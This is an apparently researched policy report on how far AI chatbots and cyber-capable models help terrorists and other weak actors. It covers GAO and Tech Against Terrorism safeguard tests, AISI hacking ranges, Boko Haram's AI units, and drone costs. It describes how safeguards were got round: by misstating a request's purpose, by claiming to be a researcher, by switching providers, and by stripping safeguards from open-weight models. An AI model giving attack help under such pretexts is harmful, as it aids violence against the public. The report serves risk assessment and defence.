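GAO first worked out with experts which parts of the plans it could safely check. It judged the plans viable after research, interviews with experts and surveillance of the places named in them. The plans still contained mistakes, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), an Associated Press report. One plan put roads in the wrong places, and in another case investigators noticed high walls that would make the targets hard to see.

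Anthropic replied that it could not verify the findings, but did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remains, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it tries to improve safety with each release. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans to hold hearings on AI risks when she takes over the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027.

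GAO's test is good evidence that safeguards on popular chatbots did not stop determined professionals. It is weaker evidence about novices, and GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. People have long planned bombings and shootings without AI, and the results show what the chatbots produced but not how much they improve a person's planning.

Four successful attempts also do not show how often chatbots comply. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots with accounts posing as 13-year-old boys who were planning school shootings, assassinations or bombings. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75 percent of cases and discouraged violence in 12 percent, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Only Claude reliably discouraged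 the supposed attackers. But Claude was among the four chatbots that produced plans for GAO, so a model that does well on simple requests may still comply when a user persists.

### The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works to keep terrorists from exploiting the internet, tested many more models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Its founder, Adam Hadley, describes the method in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026). The organization listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, tested the 27 models on 26 of them, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each model got one written question at a time, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal.

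In some prompts the user stated a wish to cause harm, in some the user gave no harmful purpose, and in others the user claimed to be a researcher. Graders counted a response as compliance if it helped with the request, even if it opened with a refusal. The benchmark produced several percentages that measure different things and are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
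| Full refusal | 57% | Responses in which the model declined to help |
| Hedged compliance | 15% | Responses that began with a refusal and then gave the content anyway |
| Usable uplift | About a third | Responses that gave real help beyond an ordinary web search |
| Compliance, harmful purpose stated | 17% | Helpful responses when the user admitted wanting to cause harm |
| Compliance, research purpose stated | 42% | Helpful responses to the same requests from a supposed researcher |
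| Compliance, safeguards removed | 89% and 100% | Helpful responses from two models that other people had altered |

All these figures come from a single pilot round, published in July 2026. The failure rate is 43 percent if any response short of a full refusal counts as a failure, and about 33 percent if only usable help counts. The two altered models raise the average slightly. If every model answered the same number of prompts, the other 25 gave less than a full refusal about 39 percent of the time.

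Hadley regards every figure as a lower bound, because ordinary users keep asking after a refusal. That is a good argument about the models' willingness to help, but it is less convincing about uplift, because the graders judged text and did not watch anyone try to use it. An average over 27 models is also a poor guide to what a particular attacker could get, because the attacker can choose the most permissive model.

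The models refused about 80 percent of prompts about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about planning, autonomous operations and avoiding detection. Hadley suspects that developers built safeguards around the questions they expected. Some of these subjects also have many innocent uses, so a blanket refusal would turn away legitimate users, such as a journalist who might ask the same question about keeping messages private as a terrorist would.

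Closed models were not consistently safer than open-weight ones. Claude ranked safest along with Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese model MiniMax was close behind. But an open-weight model's ranking applies only to the version its developer published, since users can remove the safeguards.

### What a search engine would have found

The usual objection to such findings is that a search engine would have turned up the same material. Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure what the model added by having software run equivalent web searches for a prompt and collect what a competent person could find in a comparable time. It then graded how far the model's answer went beyond those results. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, it also assessed accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer provides no uplift.

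Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about such weapons or explosives that went beyond what was publicly available online. Nine gave accurate instructions that somebody could act on. These results count against the strongest form of the objection, that chatbots only repeat what a search would find. However, the models gave about 90 answers each on average, and one answer that went beyond public information was enough to put a model among the 15.

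A better answer on paper may also make little difference to what a person achieves. In Amazon's trial of written attack plans, people with AI did materially better than people with only the internet for just one of four weapon types. Hadley replies that the objection is based on the idea of a single decisive disclosure, while a chatbot may help an isolated person through many small corrections and encouragements over a long exchange. This is plausible, but the pilot provides no evidence for it because it tested only single questions.

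### Breaking into a simulated network

Hacking is the easiest harmful ability to test directly, because a model can do the whole job on a computer and nobody gets hurt if the target is a simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated network, or cyber range, called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

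In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview failed on another range, which simulated industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery.

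The Last Ones was an easy target in several ways. AISI had planted a chain of weaknesses for the model to find, and the model began with access to the network. No security staff responded to it, and actions that would have triggered alarms did not count against it.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range followed many recommended security practices and had no planted attack route. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this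 range were 78 percent, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so its true rate is probably higher.

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

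Almost anyone could afford $168, but that price did not include getting past the safeguards, which AISI had switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network also had no security team and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders could matter a great deal. If an intruder takes 200 actions and each has a 1 percent chance of attracting attention, a security team has about an 87 percent chance of noticing at least one. A small organization without a security team would not have that protection.

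Tests on real products gave less one-sided results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, tested whether the model could find unknown flaws in software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but on none in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 14 to 17 percent in the first three categories. A weak actor may not need to solve the hardest problems, since many real organizations are closer to The Last Ones than to Zero Energy.

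### How far open-weight models trail

A weak actor who cannot get past the safeguards on a frontier model can use an open-weight model instead, so the danger depends partly on how long open-weight models take to catch up. Raschka and Epoch AI found that they now take about three to four months on general benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an average gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale.

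Mozilla made its own estimate from METR's data on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It found that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, which means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

The lag in hacking is somewhat longer. In mid-2026 AISI tested two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, on 70 short hacking tasks and on its ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a long attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro also did relatively worse on the long attack than on the short tasks.

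| What the researchers compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| General index, December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days for the leading open-weight model, 177 for the leading American one |
| General index, 2026 average (Epoch AI) | About 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, open-weight models from January to September 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |

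AISI treats the results from its ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. But an attacker working alone needs a model that can complete a whole attack, so the longer lag may matter more. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not tune its setup to get their best performance.

A larger open-weight model, Kimi K3, followed in July. In a joint British and American test, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to Hadley. Kimi K3's result is close to the 16 steps that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged on The Last Ones, which suggests a lag of about five months.

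If a lag of 4 to 7 months continues, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability between March and June 2027. AISI warns against extrapolating this way. It measured the lag against models released up to February 2026, and does not know whether open-weight developers will reproduce the unusually large jumps that closed models have made since April. Open-weight developers could also lengthen the lag by filtering hacking material out of their training data.

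AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models. But an organization that is slow to install fixes will gain little from it.

### What the models need to run

The largest open-weight models do not fit on a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each takes half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, or about 44 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. At $2,500 a card, the cards alone would cost about $110,000, not counting the machines to hold them. Few lone attackers could pay that, but it is about a quarter of what the September 11 plot cost.

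An attacker can also rent an open-weight model from one of the many companies that run them for paying customers. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on one of its ranges cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they matched. Renting gives outsiders some control again, because the host can check its customers and cut them off. Hadley therefore calls the size of these models a "logistics barrier" and worries that somebody in a permissive country will offer a frontier-scale model without safeguards to anyone with an account.

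A model that runs on the attacker's own machine has no such host. Hadley argues that an open-weight model without safeguards is almost exactly the kind of cheap, simple and adaptable tool that terrorists have preferred, though for most physical attacks it would supply only advice.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models able to run on one gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the leading models. If that lag still holds and applies to hacking, a home computer in December 2026 can run a model close to Claude Opus 4.6, which on average got halfway through an attack on a small, weakly defended company. By April 2027, it could run a model that matches Mythos Preview, which sometimes finished that attack. Both dates are probably too early, because open-weight models have so far done worse on long attacks than on short tasks.

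## Terrorist use of chatbots in practice

The most detailed evidence of what terrorists do with chatbots comes from northeastern Nigeria. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, a study of the jihadist movement Boko Haram whose title quotes a former commander. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Boko Haram's two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and JAS.

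Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She told France 24 in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that even after almost a decade of working on Boko Haram, she had to build trust before people would talk about AI. Her interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine. They were likely to know about the group's use of AI and were not a cross-section of its fighters.

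The interviews took place in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). Most of the interviewees had left by then, so their accounts cover 2023 and 2024. Only one person could describe AI use as late as 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The chatbots they used were among the best of their day but far weaker than current ones. If Epoch AI's estimate of the lag between the best models and those that run on a gaming computer still holds, such a computer can now run a better model than any of them. The study is therefore direct evidence of what low-capability AI can do for an armed group.

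### Training and AI units

Foreign operatives, some linked to the Islamic State, held repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected ISWAP commanders to use AI. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. A former member told Juelich that the trainers used a projector to show how the tools worked. They also supplied laptops and paid subscriptions, and gave advice online afterwards. Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that the laptops had encryption software. JAS members said they got similar training through other jihadist contacts.

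Both factions then set up AI units, which ASIS International puts at five to 20 people. Their members worked behind the front line, where they asked chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders, trained other people and managed accounts with several providers. Former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

Ordinary fighters had to pass their questions up the chain of command. In *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), a podcast discussion, Juelich said that Boko Haram relies heavily on coercion and does not trust its foot soldiers with AI, or in many cases with phones. Such rules slow a group down, but only a few people then have to learn to use AI well. Because a unit shares the knowledge, the group does not lose it when one member dies or defects. A lone attacker does not have a unit like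 this or a foreign trainer to call.

The chatbots refused some requests, particularly those about weapons and explosives, and providers suspended some accounts. Former members described the restrictions as manageable. Trained users got past them or asked another company's model.

The AI companies reply that their safeguards have improved since 2024. Juelich did not test whether the same tactics would work today, but the GAO's covert test in 2026 suggests that determined users can still get harmful plans.

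### What the fighters asked

Boko Haram takes much of its equipment from soldiers and military bases, so its members often have weapons they do not know how to use. They used to wait for contacts in the wider jihadist network to answer their questions, or for a trainer to visit. Juelich told Byman and Bacon that commanders began asking a chatbot instead, and learned how to maintain and repair captured weapons much sooner.

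Former members also said that AI helped them make more powerful explosives. One commander told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But the chatbots gave some false answers, and people died in experiments with explosives after apparently following AI instructions. Juelich could not tell whether the instructions were wrong or the people had carried them out badly.

Commanders also consulted AI on tactics before, during and after attacks. One former fighter recalled that the group once sent 200 men and lost 60, and that it learned from AI that sending only 20 sometimes makes sense. After attacks, commanders used chatbots to review what had gone wrong. The group also used them for logistics and to keep operations secret.

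### The motorcycle jumps

In the study's best-known story, the Nigerian army dug trenches around a base to stop attacks by motorcycle. After a trench halted one assault, ISWAP members remembered a movie in which motorcycles jumped over bridges, and asked AI how to do it. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight learned the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Riders crossed the trenches in a later assault.

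More than two ISWAP fighters died for each one who learned the jump. The idea came from a movie and a chatbot gave advice, but the riders still had to learn the skill through physical practice, as novices in a laboratory do. ISWAP could sustain these losses because it had fighters to spare and commanders willing to lose them, whereas a group of five people could not have finished the training.

Nobody outside the group has confirmed AI's role. *Incident 1624* (AI Incident Database, 2026) tentatively matches the later assault to an attack on the town of Kukawa on November 25, 2024, in which fighters crossed defensive trenches. The Nigerian news report it cites does not mention AI, and the report's web address refers to the "decisive defeat" of Boko Haram. If the match is right, riders jumped the trench but did not win the battle.

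### How far to trust the interviews

Juelich did not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's abilities, and she does not claim that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks, as HSToday points out. She relied on the memories of former members, who may have forgotten things over one to three years or credited a fashionable tool with their own ideas. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps. In Active Site's laboratory trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, but the group with AI did no better on the main measure.

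There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows how Boko Haram would have fared over the same two years without chatbots. The foreign operatives who taught commanders to use AI came through networks that have long carried weapons skills, drone knowledge and tactics between armed groups, so some of the improvement may have come from the trainers themselves. The table lists the main changes that former members described alongside other possible causes.

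| Task | Change that former members described | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Using captured weapons | Answers in camp, without waiting for outside experts | A web search might have been as quick |
| Making explosives | More powerful bombs | Foreign trainers, practice, better materials |
| Planning raids | Smaller, better-coordinated units | Lessons from earlier losses, foreign trainers |
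| Crossing trenches | Riders jumped them on motorcycles | The movie, and training that killed 18 |

The row on raids is the easiest to doubt, because a commander who has just lost 30 percent of his men might think of sending fewer without a chatbot's help.

Several things still make the broad picture credible. Members of two rival factions, trained by different people, gave similar accounts. Juelich interviewed each person about twice on average, which gave her some chance to check their stories. Graig Klein of Leiden University, who also studies jihadists' use of AI, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. The former members also volunteered failures, including false answers and deaths, which people inventing a success story would probably leave out. It is safe to conclude that Boko Haram used chatbots widely and thought them useful, but how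 much more harm it did as a result is unknown.

These accounts don't necessarily contradict the early uplift studies, in which models from 2023 gave little or no measurable help. RAND's teams were planning biological attacks, while Boko Haram's commanders were asking about guns, bombs and raids. The commanders also had experience from an insurgency that had been going on since 2009, so they could try the advice, notice when it failed and ask again. People with that much experience may well gain more from a mediocre chatbot than the beginners in the laboratory trial did.

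### Other armed groups

Boko Haram is probably not a typical case. Juelich describes it as one of the most adaptable violent groups, with a high capacity for innovation, and it has close ties to the Islamic State. She infers that the Islamic State's other affiliates have probably had similar training, because it spreads technical skills through all its branches. This is plausible, but her interviews cover only Nigeria.

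By contrast, the political scientist Tricia Bacon told Byman and Juelich after a visit to Mogadishu that Somalia's government seemed to be gaining more from AI than al-Shabaab, the jihadist group it is fighting. Cameras across the city use AI to monitor vehicles, license plates and drivers, and Bacon reports that this has sharply reduced al-Shabaab's use of car bombs there. An American air campaign discourages the group's members from using phones and the internet, because a signal can reveal their position. Al-Shabaab is also trying to learn from the Houthis in Yemen how to use drones, and an organization struggles to absorb two new technologies at once.

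Bacon does not know everything al-Shabaab is doing, and she thinks the pressure may eventually push it to use AI. She also mentions early research suggesting that chatbots refuse far fewer harmful requests in Somali than in more widely used languages. A government with cameras that can track every car in the capital can also use them against its political opponents.

The same generation of AI gave one armed group advice and helped another group's enemy watch it more closely. The difference had much to do with training, phones and air strikes. This fits the argument that cheap AI does not favor attackers in every setting.

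### Plots in Europe and North America

Boko Haram is an army of sorts, with camps and a chain of command. Some evidence on smaller actors comes from *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an October 2026 analysis by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT). It covers twelve violent plots in Europe and North America that AI chatbots supported. It focuses on operational uses and leaves out the much more common use of AI to make and spread propaganda.

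In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack with an extremist motive. They allege that the teenager used AI in the "potential planning" of the attack. They have released few details, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether AI made the alleged plan more dangerous.

ICCT counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI since the beginning of 2025, about one every two months across two continents, and the number is growing. The researchers Broekaert and Webber also found a significant increase during 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). The plotters they studied used AI to learn faster, do research, plan, visualize scenarios and get step-by-step guidance.

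What Broekaert and Webber found is at the modest end of what experts had warned about. Broekaert and Clarke recall that analysts were writing about terrorists misusing AI as early as 2018. ICCT lists risks including AI-designed weapons (even biological ones), cyberattacks, attacks with drones or driverless vehicles, and chatbots that radicalize their users. It also mentions new grievances, such as job losses, and new targets, such as data centers and the heads of AI companies.

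An older case fits the warning about radicalization. On Christmas Day 2021, police at Windsor Castle arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with Sarai, a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. Chail was later convicted of treason. Sarai was primitive by today's standards but could still keep him company, and as far as the case shows, it affected his intent more than his know-how.

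The number of plots that involve AI can rise because more people use chatbots, even if AI helps no plotter. Suppose police uncover 40 plots, 12 of them by people who use chatbots for most things. Those 12 will involve AI, whether or not it made any of them more dangerous. To show that AI has an effect, researchers would need to compare how far plotters got with AI and how far similar plotters got without it.

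The cases that become public are a skewed sample. Police find chat records after an arrest or an attack, and the records can be evidence. Careless people who typed their plans into a hosted chatbot are therefore probably overrepresented. Someone who ran a model at home and wiped the computer, or who gave up after a few bad answers, may never appear in the data.

### A general adviser or a faster search

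The strongest doubts about how much AI helps terrorists come from *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026), which the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published two months before the Boko Haram study. It concludes that AI makes some terrorist activities more efficient, but that there is limited evidence it significantly improves operations. Terrorists have been able to study targets from a laptop for years. Radicalization remains a messy human process that nobody has shown how to automate. When terrorists do innovate, they usually find new uses for ordinary things. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA built bomb timers from a cheap Swiss gadget that reminded motorists when their parking was about to run out.

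Experts quoted in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* also ask whether AI gives would-be terrorists anything they could not find elsewhere online.

Juelich told the news agency AFP, in an interview republished by eNCA, that chatbots offer something new because they give step-by-step instructions and answer specific questions. In her account, AI has become a general adviser that a commander can consult at any hour about any problem. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, similarly told the Washington Examiner in *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) that terrorist groups use AI mostly for "operational assistance", such as surveillance, choosing targets and basic bomb-making guidance.

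Some of the evidence fits either view. A fighter can look up a captured weapon with a search engine or in a manual. Juelich compares the chatbot with the old wait for an expert, but a web search might have produced the same answer the same day. No manual, however, can explain why a particular raid failed. A human adviser could have discussed it, and Boko Haram had some through its foreign contacts, but they were far away and slow to answer. For this use, the chatbot seems to have done more than a search engine does, by replacing a scarce expert.

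The Boko Haram interviews also weaken two of the skeptics' reasons for expecting slow adoption. Glazzard and colleagues note that only 13 percent of people in Chad used the internet in 2025, but an armed group needs only a few connected laptops and somebody who can use them. Glazzard and colleagues also suggest that jihadists may lose credibility by relying on machines, since they prize religious authority. Some online supporters did argue that AI was un-Islamic, but commanders who wanted to repair a machine gun apparently did not object to using it.

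The two sides disagree less than they seem to on the central point. The skeptics expected efficiency gains, and the former fighters mostly described those. CSIS likewise expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". But efficiency gains can also lead to more deaths, because a group that repairs its weapons in a day instead of a month, and loses fewer men in each raid, can attack more often with the same resources. The article's claim that operational use was largely hypothetical now looks out of date.

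The article's warning about priorities is harder to dismiss. Governments that spend money and attention on AI-enabled terrorism have less for other threats, and the article argues that cyberattacks by hostile states or organized criminals may be more likely and more damaging. Better evidence would help governments choose between these threats, but it is scattered. As Hersman points out, AI companies may see suspicious chats, intelligence agencies have classified reports, and researchers such as Juelich have interviews.

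### Interest in mass-casualty weapons

Boko Haram's reported uses of AI all concerned conventional weapons and tactics. But some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, and some said the group had considered them. Neither of the group's factions has managed to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to ADF Magazine.

These remarks concern willingness more than ability. Byman and Subrahmanian argued that groups that need to keep their supporters have reason to avoid killing on a huge scale. The interviews are slight evidence against relying on that restraint, but a few former members' opinions do not show what the leaders would decide. Al-Qaeda's leaders invested heavily in such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, yet Glazzard and colleagues conclude that the group has still not demonstrated a serious operational capability.

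Former Boko Haram members told Juelich that the main limit on the group's use of AI was a shortage of technically skilled people. The chatbots of 2024 did not remove that shortage. Later models can do more of the reasoning, but people still have to do the physical work, and the group lost 18 riders who were learning to jump a trench.

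## Attacks with cheap drones and AI-assisted hacking

ISWAP, the Boko Haram faction that lost 18 riders learning to jump a trench, can now fly drones over trenches. Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, report that it has used attack drones 15 times since 2024, mostly against Nigeria's military. Weak actors already do damage with automated tools in two fields, drones and hacking, but AI has so far contributed much more to hacking.

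### The drone record of armed groups

By 2022 researchers had identified 440 cases of non-state actors using drones, according to Brookings' *Cascading chaos*. In 2017 the Islamic State dropped an explosive from a drone on a residential complex in Iraq. In 2019 drones struck heavily guarded oil installations in Saudi Arabia. Yemen's Houthis claimed responsibility, but Brookings attributes the attack to Iran, so it is weak evidence of what an armed group could do alone.

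The most detailed recent figures come from West Africa. In September 2023 JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate there, dropped two homemade bombs from a drone on a rival militia in Mali, and neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks. The total is 235 if attacks by its separatist ally, the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), are included. The drones cost a few hundred dollars each. *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026) describes an ambush on September 28, 2026, in which JNIM struck a convoy of Malian and Russian troops with drones and then attacked on the ground, killing at least four Russians.

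These groups learned mainly from other people. An FLA spokesman told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians, who wanted to hurt Russian forces, gave the separatists a 30-day course in 2023. The group launched its first attack drones about ten months later. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region. UN experts say the Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its West African branches.

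Practice has also made the pilots better. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, studied 245 incidents up to July 2026. They rated about 71 percent of operators as basic in 2024 and 43 percent in 2025. Their modeling suggests that a shortage of drones, more than a lack of skill, now keeps the groups from doing more damage.

### What AI adds to a drone

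Most small attack drones have a pilot who watches a video feed and steers by radio. Iran's long-range Shahed drones instead fly to a destination that the crew programs before launch, as Oman Observer's *How Iran’s low-tech drones have cost the US* explains. This kind of automation does not require AI.

AI becomes useful when the drone has to interpret what its camera sees. On current Ukrainian drones, the operator picks the target and onboard machine vision flies the last few hundred meters, according to Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Once machine vision takes over, jamming the video link no longer stops the attack, and the pilot does not have to steer the hardest part. Bondar credited this help with navigation for Ukraine's much higher rate of successful strikes.

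AI could also let one person direct several drones. A group with four trained pilots can normally fly only four drones at once, but with good coordination software it would be limited by the number of drones it could buy. If Lyammouri and Milnes are right that West African groups are already short of drones, such software would help those groups less than it would help an army.

| Attack or project | How the drones were controlled | Evidence of AI |
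|---|---|---|
| Islamic State in Iraq, 2017 | Remote pilot | None |
| Saudi oil installations, 2019 | Long-range drones sent at fixed sites | None; Brookings notes that drones spread without needing AI |
| JNIM in West Africa, since 2023 | Remote pilots | None reported |
| FLA at Gao airport, Mali, March 2026 | About 25 drones launched together in two waves | None reported |
| Iran's Shaheds, 2026 | Destination programmed before launch | None needed |
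| Ukrainian frontline drones | Operator picks the target, software finishes the flight | Yes |

The Gao attack is the easiest to mistake for an AI attack because many reports called it a swarm. Lyammouri and Milnes also use the word, but they note that the attack does not meet NATO's definition, which requires the aircraft to be autonomous and to communicate in flight. FLA videos show operators adjusting a "lock" on a moving target. This could mean the drones had some tracking software, though Lyammouri and Milnes treat it as a sign of the operators' skill.

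Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, describes a small group of developers in Russia, probably freelancers, who began work on a drone swarm in May 2026. Their design let onboard software choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. They tested the design in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report a flight.

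A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. The people in both cases already had hardware and some expertise, so AI filled one gap in an existing project.

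Anthropic's threat intelligence chief, Jacob Klein, said that models are much better at such work than they were a year earlier, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Weaker models still do much worse than stronger ones. When Anthropic had models write software to steer a simulated drone into a parked, brightly colored car, Claude Opus 5's code hit the car on 80 percent of launches, while code from the open-weight Kimi K3 hit it on 15 percent. When the car was moving at road speed, the rates fell to 47 and 1.6 percent, and no model's code consistently hit a car that was camouflaged or evading the drone. For now, a weak actor would probably do better to buy a cheap ready-made guidance module than to have an open-weight model write the software.

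### The cost of stopping a drone

Justyna Gudzowska, who directs the investigative organization The Sentry, told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that "the economics favour the attacker", because a munition costing a few hundred dollars can threaten aircraft and bases worth millions. The usual measure of this imbalance is the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of stopping an attack divided by the cost of launching it. A ratio above 1 means the defender spends more than the attacker.

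The best-known cost figures come from the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Iran is stronger than the weak actors discussed here, but its Shahed is the best-documented cheap attack drone. Each one costs $20,000 to $50,000 to build, according to Fortune (2026). Fox News puts a Patriot missile, which the US Army fires at both drones and ballistic missiles, at roughly $4 million, or about 80 times the cost of a $50,000 drone. The Oman Observer reports that military protocol calls for at least two missiles per target, which raises the ratio to at least 160.

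The costs of two inexpensive interceptor drones differ widely. The Merops, a Ukrainian-developed drone that hunts other drones, costs under $20,000, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Ukrainian group Wild Hornets told Fox News that it can produce its Sting interceptor for as little as $1,400.

| Interceptor | Cost | Ratio against a $20,000 drone | Ratio against a $50,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
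| Two Patriot missiles | $8 million | 400 | 160 |
| One Patriot missile | $4 million | 200 | 80 |
| One Merops | Up to $20,000 | 1 | 0.4 |
| One Sting | $1,400 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Wild Hornets says the Sting now stops 90 percent of its targets, up from about 70 percent in the fall of 2025. Even at 70 percent, the defender would use an average of 1.4 interceptors to stop each drone. Together they would cost about $2,000, a tenth of the price of the cheapest Shahed in the table. These figures come from the manufacturer and leave out the cost of radar, pilots and training.

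The attacker's cost is uncertain too. An academic in Tehran gave Phenomenal World (2026) a second-hand estimate of about $4,000 per Shahed, which the publication did not verify. At that price, a single Patriot would cost 1,000 times as much as its target, and a $20,000 Merops would cost five times as much. Arthur Erickson, who runs an American drone manufacturer, told The News that the overall cost ratio favors Iran by at least 10 to 1 and perhaps by 60 or 70 to 1. His range may be lower than the Patriot ratio because American forces do not fire Patriots at every drone.

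But whether a defender should fire depends on the value of the target as well as the cost ratio. Suppose a $35,000 drone has an even chance of destroying a $50 million fuel depot, for an expected loss of $25 million. If two Patriots costing $8 million in total stop the drone 90 percent of the time, firing them saves an average of $22.5 million. That is worthwhile even though they cost about 230 times as much as the drone. If the target is an empty warehouse worth $1 million, the defender should not fire, because the missiles cost more than the warehouse.

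The ratio is more useful for judging who can keep fighting longer. A hundred such drones would cost the attacker $3.5 million, and shooting them down with Patriots would cost the defender $800 million. The defender might also run out of missiles before money. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones in the opening days of the war, according to The News. OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026) reported that within a few weeks there were signs the United States might use up its interceptors before Iran used up its drones. Ukraine also needs Patriots to stop Russian ballistic missiles, so each one fired at a drone leaves fewer for that purpose.

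Cheap interceptors ease both problems if they are in the right place. TRT World reported that the United States had sent thousands of Merops interceptors, which use AI to hunt their targets, to the Middle East, but it was unclear how many were in use. The final layer of defense is a gun that fires inexpensive rounds at drones less than a mile from their target, so every site needs its own gun.

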